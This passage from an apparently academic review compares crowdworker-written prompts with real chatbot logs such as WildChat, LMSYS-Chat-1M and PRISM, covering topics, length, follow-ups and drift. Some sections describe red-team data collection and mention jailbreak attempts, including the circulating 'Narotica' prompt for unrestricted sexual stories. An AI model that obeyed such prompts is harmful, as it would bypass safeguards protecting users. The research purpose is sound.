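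### Speaking as oneself, as someone else or as an attacker

In its values instruction, PRISM asked participants to speak as themselves, but it could not ensure that they did. One participant wrote, "I can't find a job and I don't know what to do." This participant may have been unemployed, or may have had a job and thought this a plausible thing to ask. PRISM records participants' employment status, so a researcher could check how many of those who wrote such prompts were unemployed. Most personal details in the prompts, such as a quarrel with a friend or a planned trip, can't be checked this way.

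Some collectors supply the user's circumstances. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Alignment Dataset, whose English conversations come from 1,220 participants in India and the United States. In 19,981 of the 26,521 conversations, participants received one of 560 ready-made opening prompts, such as "I'm a coffee lover, can you recommend some popular cafes in Pondicherry?" A participant who doesn't drink coffee and isn't planning to visit Pondicherry would have to guess what a coffee lover would want to know next. The collectors can choose how often each kind of opening prompt occurs, but the rest of the conversation depends on how well participants imagine someone else's needs.

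The attacker's role is further from ordinary use, because the annotator is trying to make the model fail. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 workers in the United States. Anthropic asked the workers to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to be creative, and to stick to one subject per conversation. The workers chose the subjects themselves, though the instructions included a short list of examples.

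About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. The effective number of authors is therefore at most about 77, the value if the prolific 50 contributed equally and so did the rest. Some workers produced many attacks from a single template by changing a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues link this to pay, which for MTurk workers was a flat $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. The templated attacks are more direct evidence of repetition than the surveys in which annotators called their work repetitive, though the researchers did not count them.

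To see what the attacks were about, Anthropic had reviewers label 1,000 of them with up to two of 20 topics. The five most common were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- unethical but non-violent behaviour, such as lying or cheating
- bullying and harassment

Few people would bring up these subjects when asked to get help with a task. Anthropic recruited its attackers from the same two marketplaces as the annotators who asked its models for help, so the role probably explains most of the difference in topics. But it gave the attacking task mainly to its larger and less closely vetted pool of workers, so the two groups may also have differed in who they were.

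The wording of the instructions may also have steered the attackers. In the instructions, Ganguli and colleagues asked for offensive remarks, and offensive language was one of the most common topics. None of the attacks involved computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers say they could have mentioned code but preferred to prescribe little, to encourage creativity. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

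### How the writer's identity affects the topic

When annotators choose their own subjects, the topics also depend on whom the company has hired. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues measured this with an over-representation factor:

factor = group's share of the prompts on a topic / group's share of the whole sample

A group that chose topics in the same proportions as everyone else would have a factor of 1. Women wrote 168 of the 286 prompts about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 59%, and made up 48% of the sample, so their factor was about 1.2. Non-binary people wrote 14 of these prompts, or 5%, and made up about 2% of the sample, so their factor was about 2.4. Because this last factor is based on only 14 prompts, a few people's choices could change it considerably.

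Unlike the factor, the regressions separate one characteristic from another to some extent. With the instruction and the other characteristics held constant, people aged 55 and over asked more about elections and travel than those aged 18 to 24, and less about relationships and finding a job. Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants. People from almost every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. Participants from the Middle East asked much more about the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so the regression can't show whether nationality or religion was responsible.

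Still, no single group wrote all the prompts on any topic. All 158 prompts about abortion came from different people. Kirk and colleagues also looked at small sets of nearly identical prompts, and in 84% of these sets the writers were at least as varied as a random draw would produce. One set of prompts, about whether God exists, came from seven religious and seven non-religious people.

Topic choice can also affect the advice a model gives later in the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues took conversations from PRISM and the Community Alignment Dataset and added a new question at the end, for example about what salary to ask for. These are the average differences in dollars between the salaries that Gemma, a Google model, recommended after two PRISM participants' conversations:

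| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 1,483 | 1,508 |
| Different topics | 1,677 | 1,681 |

Changing the topic added roughly $170 to $190 to the difference in recommended salaries, while changing the group added at most $25. But the topics participants discussed were related to who they were. Younger people discussed job search more often, and those conversations led to lower recommendations. This helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to younger people on average.

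This connection is too weak to identify the writer reliably. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven characteristics of PRISM participants from their conversations. Gender and English proficiency were the only two it inferred more accurately than it would have by always guessing the most common group.

A company that hires younger annotators should therefore expect somewhat more prompts about finding a job, even if it keeps the same instructions. PRISM suggests that rewriting the instructions would usually change the topics more than hiring younger annotators would, at least among English-speaking people who take paid online studies.

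### No group with a need of its own

These experiments compare people given different instructions, but none has a comparison group of people who used a model because they needed something rather than because a researcher asked them to. PRISM shows that people bring up abortion more often when asked to discuss something controversial than when free to choose a topic, but it can't show how often the same people would have raised it in their everyday use of an assistant. The open-ended group in the ChatGPT trial chose their own subjects, but they had to talk for five minutes every day, even when they had nothing to ask. Neplenbroek and colleagues caution that the paid participants in their two datasets may not use models this way in daily life.

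A looser request can come closer to ordinary use. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which students used a research chatbot for about two weeks, for any text-based queries they would normally take to a language model. They sent 90 queries each on average, spread over 10 days. Their topics covered every category of text-based task in a classification of ordinary ChatGPT use, and many came from their courses. Unlike PRISM's participants, who had a session of about an hour, these students could wait until they needed something. They may still have kept embarrassing or private questions for another chatbot. The study had no comparison group with assigned topics, so it doesn't show how much the students' queries would have changed if they had needed to invent them.

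## Annotator-written prompts compared with logs of real use

Unlike those experiments, logs of real use contain conversations that people began because they wanted something. Any difference between annotators' prompts and the logs may arise because annotators have to invent their requests, but it may also arise because free chatbot websites attract unusual users. Researchers therefore need to examine the logs as closely as they examine the annotators.

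### Two free websites

Zhao and colleagues built WildChat by paying for strangers' use of OpenAI's models. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of AI models, and connected one to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other to GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it. The team removed names, phone numbers and similar details before releasing the conversations. The GPT-4 chatbot went offline from July to October 2023 for budget reasons, and about three quarters of the conversations are with the cheaper GPT-3.5.

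Zheng and colleagues obtained consent for LMSYS-Chat-1M through their website's terms of use, and their visitors didn't have to register either. Visitors could compare two anonymous models in Chatbot Arena, choose two models to compare, or talk to a single model, and the dataset includes conversations of all three kinds. Almost half of the conversations (490,712) are with one version of Vicuna, a small open model that the website offered by default. The team deliberately left in duplicates and low-quality messages.

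Neither website paid its visitors, but both gave them access to a chatbot. About 30% of WildChat's users had IP addresses in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, so some of them may have had no easier way to use it. Visitors to both sites had also agreed that strangers might read what they wrote. The tenant with the leaking ceiling might have left out her landlord's name for that reason, or gone elsewhere. But someone with a more embarrassing request might have chosen one of these sites because it didn't ask who she was.

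### Length, language and flagged messages

Both teams compared their log with older datasets and counted tokens in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also ran the users' messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar text. The table includes ShareGPT, the collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to post online.

| Dataset | Writers of the user messages | Mean tokens per user message (standard deviation) | Turns in English | User turns flagged | Source |
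|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Annotators | 18.9 | All | – | Zheng and colleagues |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteer annotators | 33.4 (70) | 56.0% | 0.53% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 (261) | All | 0.00% | Zhao and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Website visitors | 69.8 (143) | 78.0% | 3.08% | Zhao and colleagues |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users | 94.5 (626) | 92.4% | 0.16% | Zhao and colleagues |
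| WildChat | Website visitors | 296 (1,609) | 52.9% | 6.05% | Zhao and colleagues |

Zheng and colleagues report an average of 36.9 tokens per prompt for OpenAssistant, counted over a larger set of conversations. Their average for HH probably counts some messages several times. They list 338,704 HH conversations, about twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues reported, so they seem to have counted the two versions of each comparison separately. An opening prompt would then be counted again at every later turn.

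The prompts in HH and OpenAssistant are shorter than those in the two website logs, possibly because annotators type little to save time, while users type or paste whatever their problem requires. That explanation doesn't account for Dolly, whose prompts are longer on average than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or for InstructGPT, where the annotators' prompts were longer than the customers'.

Users' messages can also be as short as annotators' when the service resembles a search engine. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through the share links of five chatbot services. Messages to Perplexity, a service built around web search, averaged 33 tokens, the same as OpenAssistant's, while messages to Google's Gemini averaged 185. *Search Arena* (2025) collected prompts from a website for comparing models that search the web. By that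 paper's own measure of length, these prompts averaged 57, compared with 595 for WildChat's.

A small number of very long messages probably pull up WildChat's average. Its standard deviation is more than five times its mean, so some messages must be many times longer than the average. For example, if 95% of messages averaged 60 tokens and the other 5% averaged 4,770, the mean would be 296. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) describes a check of the 200 longest prompts in a later version of WildChat, alongside 500 random ones. The longer prompts were mostly attempts to get round a model's safety rules, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text. Unlike the tenant, the annotator has no document from before the conversation to paste.

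The mix of languages in a dataset depends on whom the project reaches. OpenAssistant has a smaller share of English than LMSYS-Chat-1M, and nearly 18% of its turns are in Spanish, compared with 2.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.7% in WildChat. WildChat has far more Chinese (13%) and Russian (12%) than LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has under 3% of each. An English-only collection such as HH differs in language from worldwide use, but a company could correct that by hiring annotators who speak other languages.

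The flagged shares are rough estimates. Zhao and colleagues checked only 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 4%. The share also depends heavily on the detection tool. When they ran a second detector, Detoxify, over WildChat, at least one of the two tools flagged 10.5% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.7%.

Of the content OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, 89% was sexual, and much of this came from requests for stories. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) identified 275,635 story requests in WildChat, 10.8% of the prompts it examined. It classed 43.5% of the story requests as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. If both percentages refer to the same set of prompts, story requests account for more than half of the explicit prompts. OpenAssistant's volunteers, whose prompts were reviewed by other volunteers, had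 little reason to submit such requests, while Anthropic's attackers had strong reason to. A single flagged percentage for HH would therefore mean little.

### Whether one dataset covers another

Zhao and colleagues used a coverage test to check whether annotators leave out whole kinds of request, which averages can't show. They trained a copy of Meta's Llama 2 on the opening prompts of one dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts of another. If users ask for everything that annotators ask for, a model trained on users' prompts should predict annotators' prompts well.

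The measure of surprise is the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3. At 1 in 20 the loss is 3.0, so lower is better.

The model trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other model except those trained on the two datasets themselves. It also came close to the best score on Dolly and on Alpaca, whose prompts came from a language model. Some of this success may come from WildChat's size. The researchers trained on 70% of each dataset, so the WildChat model had far more training prompts than the one trained on Dolly, which has 15,011 items, and more training data helps a model predict almost any prompt.

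The test is also a poor measure of how often each kind of request occurs. If only 1% of WildChat's prompts resembled OpenAssistant's, an ideal model that had learned both kinds perfectly would still give each OpenAssistant prompt at least a hundredth of the probability that a specialist model would give it. This adds at most log(100), or 4.6, to the loss for the whole prompt, which is about 0.14 per token over 33 tokens. If the share were 10%, the increase would be at most 0.07 per token, so a tenfold difference in frequency would change the score by less than 0.1. A real model learns rare kinds of prompt less well than an ideal one, but a good score still shows mainly that WildChat contains some such prompts.

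Zhao and colleagues also compared the datasets by meaning. They converted 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset into lists of numbers, as Kirk and colleagues did for PRISM, and plotted them on a flat map with similar prompts close together. WildChat's points overlapped almost perfectly with those of every other dataset and also filled areas that the others left empty. The mapping method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together but distorts distances and densities, so the size of an empty area doesn't show how many requests annotators missed. Both tests support the claim that WildChat is more varied than the older datasets. Testing whether annotators ask for some things too often and others too rarely would require counts of requests by kind.

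### Users' requests and research tasks in 2023

*The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) was an early comparison of users' requests with the tasks that language researchers studied. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 name the task in each of 94,145 pieces of ShareGPT conversations, then merged the 13,783 different names into broader types. Three graduate students checked 100 of the labels and found none completely wrong.

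Writing help made up 21.3% of the requests and coding help 19.9%. The researchers then sorted 2,911 English text datasets from Hugging Face by task. More than two thirds were for question answering or text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. In almost all the ShareGPT requests, users asked the model to write something freely. Users also wanted advice (3%), plans (2.7%) and designs (2.5%), which the research datasets seldom covered. One user asked for a route from London to Nice for an electric car, with charging stops and at most five hours' driving a day.

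The comparison gave every dataset equal weight regardless of size, and researchers had built many of the datasets to test a single skill, not to reflect what users ask for. It also dates from a time when chatbot developers still reused such datasets for training. HH and OpenAssistant had already moved to open-ended requests, so the comparison shows a gap between users and older research, not between users and annotators.

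### Enthusiasts and scripts

Zheng and colleagues say that most of their website's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. WildChat had similar users. Zhao and colleagues expect that most of them had some connection with the IT community, because of where the team hosted the chatbots. They also mention that people had shared the link on several Reddit forums.

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested how unusual WildChat's users were. They compared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They left out WildChat conversations from after August 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini sort the conversations from both sources into the same 30 subjects. WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users, who used it on at least 26 days in six months,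 than to that of users active on ten days or fewer.

Heavy use explains only part of the difference between WildChat and Copilot. Creative writing made up 3.5% of conversations among Copilot's least active users and 6.4% among its most active, but 21.6% among WildChat's least active users. Programming rose from 5.1% to 8.9% across the same two Copilot groups and made up 14.5% of WildChat. Questions about homes and cars fell from 4.9% to 2.6% in Copilot and made up 1.2% of WildChat. WildChat therefore differs from occasional Copilot use in the same direction as heavy Copilot use does, but by more. Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it belonged to a search engine, and in April 2024 simple factual lookups made up 62% of its conversations.

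Some of the messages in the logs came from programs. When Zheng and colleagues sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M's prompts into 20 groups, two of the groups contained many near-copies of one template, which someone had probably submitted in batches with a script. The problem is much larger in WildChat-4.8M, where Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates that together made up 39% of the dataset. They counted a conversation as templated if at least 99 others had the same first 500 characters. The most common template, with about 200,000 copies, set up a character called Zexy for a group chat in an online game. Others were for translating recipes into French or checking whether a text was a job advertisement.

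Someone presumably wanted those recipes in French, but one developer's need can appear in the log thousands of times. Nearly all the largest templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, after the period the original WildChat covers. The main exception, a template used to request image descriptions for the image generator Midjourney, makes up 4.55% of WildChat-4.8M.

People also copy one another's prompts by hand. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 uses of "Narotica", a prompt circulating online that tells the model to write sexual stories without restrictions. On average, each of the 211 users sent it about 18 times. Anthropic's attackers also reused templates, so repetition doesn't distinguish paid writers from unpaid ones.

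Researchers who use WildChat have to decide how to handle duplicate prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests models' explanations of their own behaviour, keeps at most five prompts that begin with the same 100 characters. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* removes exact duplicates and empty messages, which reduces 3.2 million conversations to 2.3 million prompts. Removing duplicates shows more accurately how varied the requests are, but it also makes common requests look rarer, because thousands of people may independently type "hi".

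### Coding or writing help

People's main uses seem to differ between the two logs. Zheng and colleagues used a program to group prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M by meaning. Five of the 20 groups were about coding and software, and the researchers describe these as the majority of the questions. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier to label the opening prompts of English conversations in a sample of 1,000 from WildChat. It put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing" and 6.7% under coding.

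Part of this disagreement comes from the methods. Zheng and colleagues included follow-up messages and dropped prompts longer than 1,536 characters, which would remove many requests to edit a pasted document. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier with a very broad category for writing.

*How2Everything* (2026), a project on step-by-step instructions, applied a single set of categories to both logs and compared the results with the shares that OpenAI has published for ChatGPT. In this selection, the writing row adds up editing, personal writing, translation, arguments and summaries, and fiction:

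| Kind of request | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, all five kinds | 29.9% | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| Fiction alone | 7.1% | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Computer programming | 13.2% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Specific information | 13.5% | 8.7% | 18.3% |
| How-to advice | 5.5% | 3.4% | 8.5% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 1.4% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Greetings and chitchat | 5.8% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
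| Questions about the model | 4.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

Most of the disagreement disappears. Writing is far more common than programming in both logs, and WildChat's share of writing falls from 62% to 35%. Some of that fall may come from the later conversations in WildChat-4.8M, but changing the categories can clearly shift a figure substantially on its own.

The remaining differences fit what people used the two websites for. Visitors who had come to compare models asked about the model itself more than ten times as often as ChatGPT's users did. Image requests made up 6.1% of WildChat and 0.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Midjourney template could account for most of WildChat's share.

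The full set of 23 categories also allows a rough measure of the overall mismatch:

mismatch = ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two shares in each category)

At least 32% of the conversations in either LMSYS-Chat-1M or WildChat-4.8M would have to move to another category for that log to match ChatGPT. For the two logs to match each other, the figure is 26%, so they differ from each other almost as much as either differs from ChatGPT. A researcher who compared annotators' prompts with only one log could easily mistake a peculiarity of that website for an effect of paying people to write.

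OpenAI's figures are the best available guide to ChatGPT use, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish only totals, so outsiders can't reread the conversations or classify them differently. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which compares Australian WildChat conversations with OpenAI's global data, warns that the two sources may cover different periods and users and classify conversations differently. Its comparison is therefore only descriptive, and the same caution applies to the table above.

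### Histories that people donate

Researchers can avoid the peculiarities of a free website by paying people to share their existing ChatGPT histories. Payment affects who takes part and perhaps which conversations they delete before sharing, but it can't have affected what they asked ChatGPT a year earlier.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations this way from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The conversations run from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers recruited the donors through Clickworker, a marketplace for small paid online tasks that is similar to the marketplaces that supply annotators. The study therefore shows what people who do such tasks ask a chatbot in their own unpaid use.

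Using OpenAI's categories, the researchers found a mix of uses broadly similar to OpenAI's global one. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of conversations, seeking information 22.0%, writing 21.5% and technical help 8.5%. Personal matters accounted for 55–64% of conversations in each country, while work and coursework each made up about a fifth overall. When the donors used ChatGPT for work, they often wanted help with CVs, job applications, professional emails or social media posts.

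The researchers also grouped each country's conversations by meaning, without fixed categories. The largest group was health and wellness in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and it was translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan (7.2%). Ways of earning money online came up often in India and Pakistan, which may reflect Clickworker's membership more than either country as a whole. Two thirds of the donors were men, and the typical donor in Pakistan was 24.

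One of the researchers read 400 conversations that a classifier had marked as expressing feelings or personal reflections. Hardly any contained only that. People described their circumstances and then asked for something that depended on those circumstances. One listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another had paid a large sum to an online seller who had stopped replying. An annotator could easily ask what a medicine does, but she would have to make up the symptoms. By the end of the period, the classifier marked about a fifth of conversations this way. The true share is probably lower, because a check against human labels found that only about a third of the conversations it marked were marked correctly.

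Donated histories are also a selective sample. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered 138,231 conversations from people who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes occasional users. Clickworker's members are comfortable online, and those with the most private histories may have declined to upload them.

Share links select for different kinds of conversation. Yan and colleagues found their ShareChat conversations through the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of public web pages. They note that people probably share exchanges that went well or seemed interesting, and seldom share dull or failed ones. On average across the five services, 39.6% of user messages sought information, 12.4% wanted technical help and 10.1% wanted help with writing. The classifier could not categorize another 19%. The figure for writing is about 30% in the website logs, and it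 may be lower here because people don't publish the emails they had a chatbot improve.

### Differences that hold across the logs

Requests for help with writing and code appear in all these sources, whatever attracted the users, but their shares vary widely with the users and the method of sorting. Writing made up 10% of ShareChat's messages but 62% of the sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations. Coding made up 4% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's figures but 20% of the ShareGPT requests. PRISM's topics, by contrast, included neither programming nor editing a document. This is the most consistent sign that annotators leave out tasks that require a document or program of their own. However, the sources were sorted by different methods, and PRISM's limit on the length of replies may have discouraged such requests. *How2Everything* didn't label HH, OpenAssistant or PRISM, so annotators' mismatch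 on the scale used above is unknown.

Message lengths also vary more in most of the logs than in the annotator-written prompts, even where the averages agree. Perplexity's users and OpenAssistant's volunteers both averaged 33 tokens, but the standard deviation was 262 for the users and 70 for the volunteers. It was 626 in ShareGPT and over 1,600 in both WildChat and ShareChat, compared with 261 in Dolly. The exception is LMSYS-Chat-1M, at 143, perhaps because many of the small models on that site could accept only short texts. A collection can therefore have a realistic average length and still contain very few messages with a long document pasted in.

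The rate of flagged messages is higher on the two anonymous websites, but not in every source. ShareGPT's rate (0.16%) is below OpenAssistant's (0.53%), presumably because people don't post sexual stories under a public link. ShareChat's rate is 2.9%, so the rate varies even among collections of shared conversations. A developer can't tell from these figures how often a particular product's users will send such requests, especially if those users have to log in.

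For some everyday subjects, the website logs may reflect real use no better than annotators' prompts do. Health and self-care make up 5.7% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's figures, and health is prominent in the donated histories too, but it accounts for only 1.1% of WildChat-4.8M and 1.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A developer who added WildChat to an annotator-written collection to make it more realistic would gain pasted documents, code and a lot of fiction, but few health questions.

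## What happens after the first message

Most of these comparisons concern opening prompts, but reward models also learn from later turns. HH has about four preference comparisons per conversation, so roughly three in four came after the annotator had received an answer and thought of something else to say.

A tenant who wants help with an email stops writing to the assistant when the email is fit to send or when she gives up. An annotator playing her may have to continue even if the first draft is one she likes. The annotator can then invent a complaint, ask for a slightly different email or change the subject.

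### How long conversations last

Kirk and colleagues required PRISM's participants to continue every conversation for at least one turn beyond the first. They also asked participants to vary the length between 2 and 10 turns, so that the rule would not leave an artificial pattern in the data. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with a sharp drop-off after the second. Many participants apparently wrote the one required extra message and then stopped.

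WildChat's users had no minimum number of turns to complete. Zhao and colleagues found that about 41% of the users' conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten. The average was 2.5 turns, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.3 in OpenAssistant, whose volunteers added messages one task at a time.

PRISM's conversations are longer than WildChat's on average, but only because 59% of WildChat's ended after a single answer. The rest averaged about 4.7 turns:

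(2.52 − 0.59 × 1) / 0.41 ≈ 4.7

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on users' follow-ups, implies a lower figure of about 3.7 user messages for the multi-turn WildChat conversations it examined. PRISM's participants continued more often than WildChat's users, but by either figure their conversations were no longer than those of the WildChat users who continued. HH's conversations are of similar length, at about four turns.

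In real use, the length of a conversation depends a good deal on the task. Among Australian WildChat users, translation took 1.35 turns on average and image requests 1.08, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, while learning, advice and brainstorming took more turns. Someone who wants a sentence translated usually has it after one reply. An annotator who opens with a translation request and must keep the conversation going has to find another sentence to translate or another subject.

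Users also seem to continue longer when more depends on the answer. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had a model rate the stakes in 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Conversations about trivial, reversible tasks averaged 6.5 turns, and those with the highest stakes averaged 12.4. Part of the difference may arise because a longer conversation gives the rating model more evidence of high stakes. Both averages are far above WildChat's, perhaps because models and habits have changed since 2023 or because the two studies count turns differently. If higher stakes do make people continue, annotators lack one of the main reasons for a long conversation.

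Researchers can pay people and still let them bring their own tasks. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,058 people on Prolific and gave them up to ten minutes for each of two everyday tasks of their choice. The median conversation had eight messages, counting both sides, compared with two in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Participants could stop whenever they liked, but the researchers had told them that the study would take about 20 minutes, and the platform rejected the few who finished unusually quickly. The tutorial's example was planning an entire trip, so participants may well have picked tasks that would fill the time.

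Annotators may also have less to correct than users. Bai and colleagues point out that the quality of HH's help conversations tends to rise as they go on, because they continue from the preferred reply. PRISM's conversations continue with the top-rated model. A WildChat user received only one reply and had to carry on from it. Users of an equally good model would therefore see more mistakes than annotators, even if both groups reacted to mistakes in the same way.

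### Measuring topic drift

Topic drift is the movement of a conversation's subject away from that of its opening prompt. Researchers can measure it with embeddings, the kind of number lists that Kirk and colleagues used to group PRISM's prompts by meaning. If e_1 is the embedding of the first user message and e_t that of a later one, two distances describe the movement:

distance from the opening = 1 − cos(e_1, e_t)

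distance from the previous message = 1 − cos(e_(t−1), e_t)

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the distance, as *SPASM* (2026) notes when it applies the same formula to simulated dialogues.

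Two invented conversations show why both distances are useful. Each has four user messages and begins with the tenant's email to her landlord. In the first, she then asks what repairs a landlord must make, how to end a lease early, and what to check when viewing a new flat. In the second, she asks for a firmer email, a shorter one, and a recipe for lentil soup. Suppose the embeddings are arrows on a flat sheet of paper. Each follow-up in the first conversation turns the arrow by 30 degrees. In the second, the two requests about the email turn it by 10 degrees each, and the request for the recipe turns it by 70.

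| | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift: distance from the opening | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gradual drift: distance from the previous message | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Abrupt switch: distance from the opening | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt switch: distance from the previous message | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Both conversations end equally far from their opening messages, so a researcher who compared only the first and last messages would miss the difference between them. Measuring how far each message is from the previous one reveals it, because that distance stays small throughout the first conversation but jumps at the soup recipe in the second.

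*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured the embedding distance between later messages and the opening in Reddit threads and in conversations between language models. At message 2, the distance averaged 0.690 on Reddit and 0.283 between models. Most early Reddit replies presumably still address the original post, so a distance of 0.69 doesn't by itself mean that the subject has changed. Interpreting a drift score requires comparing it with others from the same embedding model.

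Message length can also affect the distance between embeddings, which is a particular problem for follow-ups because they are often very short. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes a student who told ChatGPT to "write that in simpler words". This message doesn't mention the topic, so its embedding may be far from that of the opening prompt even though the topic hasn't changed. Researchers can reduce the problem by embedding each message together with the reply it refers to, or by having someone label how the message relates to what came before.

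The distances can also show who is moving the conversation. In an exploratory analysis of voice conversations, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that users moved further from the initial context than the model did.

### What users write next

Studies that label follow-ups define a new request differently. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a strict definition, which excludes any message that contains a correction such as "No" or a word such as "it" or "these" that refers to an earlier turn.

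*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* uses a much broader definition. It classed about 55% of the follow-ups in multi-turn WildChat conversations as new requests, 36% as retries of the same request with some feedback on the reply, 7% as retries without feedback, and 2% as positive feedback. The 55% is a poor measure of how often users changed the subject, because it includes cases where a user typed "hi" and then asked for a poem, or asked for a second translation on the same theme as the first.

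Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, separated completely new requests from those that build on the earlier task. They removed duplicates and repeated templates from three logs, then had a model label the English conversations. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one follow-up of each kind, so one conversation can count in several rows.

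| Kind of follow-up | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends or deepens the earlier task | 30.2% | 22.4% | 60.5% |
| Asks for a new variation of it | 26.9% | 17.6% | 35.4% |
| Retries or revises it | 19.5% | 18.0% | 33.1% |
| Makes a completely new request | 14.2% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

Completely new requests are about equally common in all three logs. Extensions are twice as common in ShareGPT as in WildChat, perhaps because people prefer to share conversations that produced something useful.

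Some abrupt switches happen only because a user didn't open a new chat. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 people in the United States, who were paid to share them. Because people pursue several unrelated topics in one session, the researchers split the longer sessions wherever consecutive prompts shared too few words. This produced about 395,000 pieces from more than 1.1 million prompts. If the tenant asks for a soup recipe in the same chat as her email, the log records a large drift, but she has only finished one task and begun another.

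Many other follow-ups correct the model. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, students often began such messages with "i mean" or "no i meant", as in "no i mean without using boolean". Some corrections added a condition the student had left out, and others repeated one that ChatGPT had misread. Shao and colleagues found friction, such as a misunderstanding, in 49.7% of their Claude.ai conversations, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those. Users visibly gave up on the output in only 1–2% of conversations. The true share is probably higher, since someone who closes the window in frustration leaves the same record as someone who got what she wanted.

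The most detailed figures on pushback come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands. A model sorted the developers' messages into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and messages without pushback. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

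Users can push back often without changing the subject. Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's work but keeps the same goal. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

Pushback may be less common outside coding. A developer can run the code, see it fail, and base her next message on the error, whereas the tenant can't test her email this way. The developers in SWE-chat had also chosen to record their sessions in public, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters.

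Even a complete transcript doesn't show all of a user's dissatisfaction. Jin and colleagues asked participants to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One participant, who had little experience of travelling abroad, asked for help preparing for a trip and got a standard checklist. The participant privately noted that it was generic and overlooked the conference the trip was for. The next message mentioned neither complaint and only asked for a structured breakdown. Participants generally continued the task whether or not they were satisfied. But they knew the researchers would evaluate their notes, which may have encouraged them to form clearer opinions than usual.

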